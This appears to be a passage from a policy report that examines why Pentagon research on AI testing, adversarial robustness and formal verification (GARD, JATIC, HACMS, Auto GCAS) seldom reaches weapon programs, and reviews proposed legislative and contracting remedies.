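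The Explainable AI program fits this account. DARPA designed it for analysts and operators, but testers took up its toolkit instead. The account is also consistent with Larry Lewis's remark that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm.

Auto GCAS does not fit this explanation. Its users hadn't asked for it, and at least one pilot expected to switch it off after a single false alarm. The demand came from offices that were responsible for reducing accidents and had money to spend.

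Some offices do ask for assurance. The Pentagon has asked companies for ways to measure troops' trust in AI and for a general evaluation harness. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which examined 13 federal AI purchases in depth, found that the Army's Project Linchpin had a contract for test and evaluation services. Linchpin builds shared infrastructure for the Army's AI, and it isn't publicly known whether its testers use any of the research described here. But the offices that want assurance generally don't control the budget for the system that needs it, such as a particular drone or fighter, and the explanation is more accurate when narrowed to that claim.

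### No rule requires it

A program manager with a tight budget pays first for what the contract and test rules require, so assurance is easy to cut if it is optional.

The Responsible AI Toolkit and JATIC's software are both optional, and no weapon program is known to use either. The same is probably true of GARD's attack software. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) compares how the Army, Navy and Air Force buy AI. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, found that neither the security provisions of the 2026 defense act nor the Pentagon's manual for testing AI-enabled systems requires adversarial testing as a formal phase of model testing. A detector could therefore do well on unfamiliar images and enter service before anyone had tested whether a printed patch could fool it.

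A good document can achieve little if it is voluntary, as the Air Force's guidebook for buying AI shows. Courtney considers it the most structured process available to any service's program managers, but they use it inconsistently because it is not a binding instruction.

A rule requiring evidence may still do little for a particular research tool. The Pentagon's test manual requires evidence, but each service decides how much is enough and which statistical methods are acceptable. Courtney gives the example of a model the Air Force has certified for monitoring aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to review the Air Force's evidence. A program that pays for unusually thorough testing therefore can't assume that other services will give the results any weight.

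Maven reached its users without a firm requirement. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that, to get new capabilities quickly, the department first funded it without well-defined or documented requirements. The early contracts were so vague that officials couldn't hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. The agency is now adding metrics and model performance requirements before it awards follow-on contracts.

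So a missing rule doesn't stop a technology that users want. The lack of a rule matters more for assurance, which users usually don't demand. As far as is known, Auto GCAS had no purchasing mandate either, but the Pentagon's target of cutting accidents by up to 75 percent gave officials a similar reason to pay for it.

### Its benefit is an accident that doesn't happen

When a safeguard works, nothing happens, so its supporters have little to show a budget office. How serious this problem is depends on how often the failure would otherwise occur. Suppose testers compare missions flown with and without a safeguard. For the difference to stand out from chance, each group needs roughly

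$$n = \frac{4\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

missions, where p₁ is the failure rate without the safeguard and p₂ is the rate with it. The formula requires a difference of two standard errors and assumes that missions fail independently. If a failure happens once in 1,000 missions and the safeguard halves the rate, each group needs about 24,000 missions. If the failure happens once in ten missions, 240 are enough.

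Many kinds of detector failure are common. Maven's models missed or misidentified more than two thirds of objects in bad weather, so testing them on a few hundred foggy images would show whether retraining had helped. The harm from a missed truck is harder to measure, but that difficulty doesn't explain a failure to run the test on foggy images.

This explanation fits deliberate attacks better. DARPA says nobody has demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, so GARD's supporters had no record of losses that their tools could reduce.

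Ground collisions are also rare per flight, but the Air Force could use decades of mishap reports and flying hours to estimate what preventing them was worth. Once Auto GCAS was in service, cockpit recordings also showed individual saves. A persuasive estimate isn't always enough, though, since Auto ICAS had one and still stalled for lack of a data link.

### General tools need costly tailoring

Researchers build general tools, but a useful test is specific to one sensor, one model and one mission. Adapting the tools can be expensive, and neither the research budget nor the program's budget covers that work.

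DARPA kept GARD's researchers away from military data and realistic military scenarios. JATIC's haze simulator needs more work before a unit can relate its settings to visibility in meters. Courtney adds two obstacles inside the services. The Army usually develops AI targeting aids within the office responsible for each vehicle, which can produce several incompatible systems for similar jobs. The services may also label their data differently, so testers in one service might have to reformat their images before checking another service's model.

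But Maven needed a lot of tailoring, and engineers who worked beside its users did it. Auto GCAS needs an accurate model of how each type of aircraft flies, but the expense can be spread across hundreds of jets. MAITE has made it fairly easy to connect a new detector to JATIC's tools, but there is still no public example of anyone using those tools on a named military system.

Assurance work costs little compared with some AI capabilities. GAO reports that proposed license fees for AI targeting software on the Army's XM-30 infantry combat vehicle were around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army rejected the proposal. The $2.2 million Kitware was awarded for a year's work on two test toolkits would have covered the fees for about seven vehicles for a year. Tailoring the toolkits to a particular program would cost extra, but the Pentagon can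 probably afford it. More likely, no one with a large enough budget has made it a priority.

### Contractors keep models and data closed

A tester needs access to a model and sometimes to its training data. If the contract doesn't provide that access, even a good test method may be useless.

Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed reported trouble with data ownership and intellectual property. Officials working on Maven held a two-day meeting about data rights and still wanted more training. Federal Emergency Management Agency officials bought AI for planning through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. They then found they couldn't require the vendor to run tests after the award. Commercial licenses can also limit a model to particular programs or users, according to Courtney.

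Some tests can still be run when the training data is closed. The Berkeley team discovered that the aircraft's shadow caused errors in TaxiNet, even though Boeing didn't reveal which images it had used to train the network. D-RISE, HEART's black-box attacks and the haze simulator need only a model's inputs and outputs. But testers need the training data to search it for duplicates, and they need the network to prove one of its properties with Marabou.

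Lack of access also can't explain why these tools seem to be absent from Maven, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency oversees the development of Maven's vision models and should be able to have them tested.

### Language models overtook the research

Most of the test tools were for image models, but the department has shifted its attention to language models. GAO reports that in July 2025 it signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. JATIC's main interface still supports only image classification and object detection.

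The dates don't fit this explanation well. The Explainable AI program ended in 2021, and GARD released its tools that December, nearly a year before ChatGPT appeared. Work to adapt Armory for the CDAO began in 2023, when language models were already attracting enormous interest, so the Pentagon was still paying for image tools after the fashion had changed.

The rise of language models doesn't explain why earlier assurance work stalled, though it may limit what JATIC can achieve from now on. There is still demand for image models, since Maven and the XM-30 both use them. The Responsible AI Toolkit has a version for generative AI, but like the first version, it isn't compulsory.

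### The methods were not good enough

Buyers may have looked at the research and correctly decided not to use it. GARD's published baseline defenses mostly failed against patches. The haze simulator's developers had not finished comparing its images with real ones. Researchers have yet to show that saliency maps tell an operator when to trust a detection. Courtney notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledges that attacks on AI currently outnumber and outmatch the available protections. Its officials also told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't yet exist.

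Auto GCAS also supports this explanation, since it had the strongest test record of any method in the table and went the furthest in the transition to fielded systems.

But some of the tools that stalled work well. GARD's attack software and Berkeley's VerifAI both exposed serious faults, yet neither is known to have been used to test a system the military was preparing to field.

Buyers also accepted Maven despite its poor results in bad weather. They had some reason to hold defenses to a higher standard, because a detector that works only on clear days is still useful then, while a defense that stops only known attacks may give its users false confidence. Poor quality is therefore a good explanation for the fate of the defenses, and probably of the trust measures, but a weak one for the test tools.

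### A check on drone software

In the 2010s, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) used formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that software has a stated property, to protect drones from hackers. HACMS dealt with conventional code, so neither the weaknesses of machine learning nor the arrival of language models can explain how widely its methods spread.

The researchers began with a hobbyist's quadcopter. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, they rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code and divided the software on its mission computer into partitions. Before the change, an attacker who broke into one part could reach everything else.

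Cofer (2018) describes how one team combined four techniques. They first modeled the system's architecture and proved its main safety and security properties. They generated software components using languages that guarantee certain security properties. A verified microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach, kept the components apart. Finally, they built the system automatically from the verified models.

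The program moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter. Boeing's engineers believed it was already secure, but professional hackers quickly got into its computers and took over the flight controls. After the redesign, DARPA gave the hackers six weeks to try again, and they failed. DARPA then gave them access to the partition that ran the camera, but they couldn't break out of it. They failed again during a flight with two test pilots aboard, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter performed.

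The guarantee covers only the properties the engineers stated and proved. An attacker confined to the camera partition might still corrupt the images. The same approach could stop a compromised vehicle detector from reaching a drone's flight controls, but it couldn't prove that the detector recognizes trucks in fog, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a truck looks like.

HACMS also planned for transition unusually well. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher describes how researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, which was open to all of them. Boeing's engineers, who alone had access to the Little Bird's software, then applied the tools to that helicopter. This is a practical way to work with closed systems if the contractor is willing to do its part.

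*Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a May briefing by a senior Pentagon software official, reports more than 20 successful transitions of DARPA's formal methods to acquisition programs. That would be a far better record than that of any AI program in this report. But the briefing doesn't name the acquisition programs or explain what counted as a transition, and the total covers several years of DARPA work, not just HACMS.

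The best-documented case is a pilot project on the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper drone, which DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced in June 2025. DARPA and the Air Force are sharing the cost, so the tools have reached at least stage 2. They reach stage 3 when engineers use them on the Reaper's own software, which has probably happened by now. The Little Bird tests don't count as stage 3, because DARPA used that helicopter as a proxy for the version that special operations forces fly.

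DARPA has still had to look for adopters. Aviation Week's *DARPA Chief Asks MRO Industry Try Hack-Proof Software* reports that the agency's director, Stefanie Tompkins, asked aircraft maintenance companies at an industry conference to try the software. The Senate Armed Services Committee eventually directed the Pentagon to write a strategy for getting the tools into production.

Shull gives four reasons for the difficulty: too few experts, the work of fitting the tools into existing development, a mistaken belief that formal methods cost too much and take too long, and a lack of policy that rewards their use. The second and fourth reasons give fairly strong support to the explanations about tailoring and missing rules, because they apply even where the method is excellent and involves no machine learning.

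An eighth explanation, which also applies to AI, is the shortage of experts. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's review said they had too little access to people such as data scientists and software engineers. A program office can't ask for a test if no one there knows it exists. DARPA has responded with a follow-on program, PROVERS, whose tools are for ordinary software developers in the defense industry, according to Collins Aerospace (2024).

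Besides security, the Reaper project offers program managers a chance at faster software upgrades. Testing a typical upgrade on an older weapon system can take 12 to 18 months, and DARPA hopes to shorten this by checking more of the code during development. Faster upgrades may appeal even to managers who care little about proofs, and JATIC's automated tests could appeal to program offices for the same reason.

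### Whether there is a pattern to explain

Most defense research may fail to transition, in which case assurance needs no special explanation. Capabilities stall too, as the Joint Fires Network did at first. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025), Radha Plumb, a former head of the CDAO, and Michael Horowitz, another former Pentagon official, argue that the department has many impressive AI pilots that never spread. They contrast these with a command-and-control program that produced a basic working version in 18 months and deployed it globally six months later. Its users had worked directly with technical experts and senior leaders, much as Maven's did.

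The objection is hard to dismiss because DARPA's overall transition rate is unknown. The assurance work in each of the seven cases counts here as one project, and only Auto GCAS reached a program of record. If one in three defense research projects of any kind got that far, seven average projects would produce at most one success about 26 percent of the time, so the result could easily be chance.

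If projects transitioned at the 84 percent rate that three Pentagon prototyping programs reported for fiscal 2023, a group of seven would do this badly only about once in 10,000 times. But many of the prototyping projects had a customer from the start, which may explain the difference better than the type of research does.

The choice of cases further weakens the comparison. Maven and Auto GCAS are in the table because they succeeded. The other programs are not a random sample either, and well-documented programs may differ from obscure ones. Air Combat Evolution, where the AI pilots went further than the trust research, allows a somewhat fairer comparison, but it is only one pair.

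Some use of open-source software may also go uncounted, because an engineer can download Marabou or IBM's attack library and use it on a military model without telling anyone. Collins Aerospace, for example, kept using methods from Assured Autonomy after its demonstrations. Some outputs at stage 1 or 2 may therefore belong at stage 3.

Hidden use is less likely to affect the findings at stage 4, which depends on a requirement, contract or budget line. Some of these are classified, but many appear in public records. The five-stage scale can't explain the gap at stage 4, since test methods are eligible for that stage.

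These cases therefore can't establish that assurance research transitions less often than defense research in general. They do show that it tends to stop before a weapon program adopts it. Offices were willing to pay for further development of several assurance projects, but Auto GCAS is the only one that a weapon program is known to have agreed to build in.

### Proposed remedies and what became of them

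Courtney proposes certification in three tiers. Low-risk software, such as a chatbot for office work, would go through automated checks within 72 hours. For tools that support missions, one service would review another's certification within 15 days. Targeting systems, autonomous weapons and other safety-critical AI would need a full assurance case. Adversarial testing would become mandatory for every AI program, and each model would move between services with a standard record of its data, components, test results and license terms.

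The tiers would match the effort to the risk, but the boundaries could be hard to draw. A vehicle detector that helps an analyst search old video would probably belong in the middle tier, but the same detector would belong in the top tier if it fed a targeting system. Courtney expects the services to resist giving up control of certification. He gives no cost estimate for the proposal, which dates from April 2026, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon has adopted it.

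The 2026 defense act already requires a team from across the department to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. According to Courtney, the team was due by June 2026 and the framework is due by June 2027. It is unclear whether the department set up the team on time.

The June 2026 House amendment is less useful for assurance than its language on transition suggests. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have the CDAO lead efforts to "develop, mature, and transition" AI technologies into operational use. It does not mention assurance tools, so the office could meet this duty by delivering capabilities alone. Most of the rest of the amendment concerns preparing for artificial general intelligence and tracking China's progress toward it. The amendment would also remove the word "transition" from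 the heading of the law it changes.

Its most promising part would give the CDAO 180 days to send Congress measurable benchmarks for each of its duties under that law, and would then require the office to explain any it missed. GAO found that the office had no measure of whether responsible AI was being put into practice, so even a few well-chosen benchmarks would be an improvement.

The House adopted by voice vote a package of amendments that included one by the same member on the same office (House Republican Cloakroom, *H.R. 8800*). The official summary mentions Chinese AI and preparations against adversaries' AI but not transition, so the June wording may have changed. The House passed the whole bill in July (House Republicans, 2026). By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had also approved a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate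 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Congress was still considering changes in early December, so the amendment is not yet law.

Other parts of the House bill address the obstacles more directly. A May draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year and extend it to AI that supports decisions about using force. Testing would have to be "commensurate with mission risk and operational consequence". A detector that feeds Maven might never fall under the current directive but would probably fall under the new policy. The Pentagon would still write the actual requirements, and the draft also calls for ways to field systems rapidly after a change to their software or data.

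This provision apparently survived in some form, because the House later adopted an amendment requiring public summaries of the reports on the policy. Under the May draft, those reports would cover which systems the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended. The summaries could give outsiders some of the information they now lack about how military AI gets approved.

The same draft would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which could supply the failure rates that supporters of assurance lack. Another section would let programs use research, procurement or operating money at any stage of a software product's life. That would remove one reason a finished research tool has to wait for a new budget line, but the tool would still need someone who wanted to use it. It is unclear whether the final law will include either section.

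For closed models, the House committee adopted a default rule in June that would give the government broader rights to contractors' technical data and software. A contractor could keep tighter restrictions only by showing that it needs them, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026). The rule's supporters are mainly concerned with repairing equipment, and contractors might dispute whether "software" includes a model's learned weights or its training data. This rule would also take effect only if the final bill includes it.

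The Pentagon could fix part of the contract problem without Congress. Its 2022 plan for responsible AI called for a toolkit of standard clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights. A clause could, for example, set a maximum miss rate in fog for a vendor's system and let the government check it. The toolkit was reportedly still under development in September 2025, according to GAO. In April 2026, GAO recommended that the department start systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and the department agreed.

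The strategy that the Senate committee ordered for formal methods was also unfinished in May 2026, when Shull asked industry for comments on a draft. It includes five ascending levels. At the first, a contractor delivers an automatically generated description of how the software fits together, and at the fifth, it delivers proofs that the software is secure against defined threats. Each level produces something a program manager can require in a contract, and a program can start with the cheaper levels. The Reaper project is collecting data on what the tools cost and how much expertise they require, and it should finish around mid-2027.
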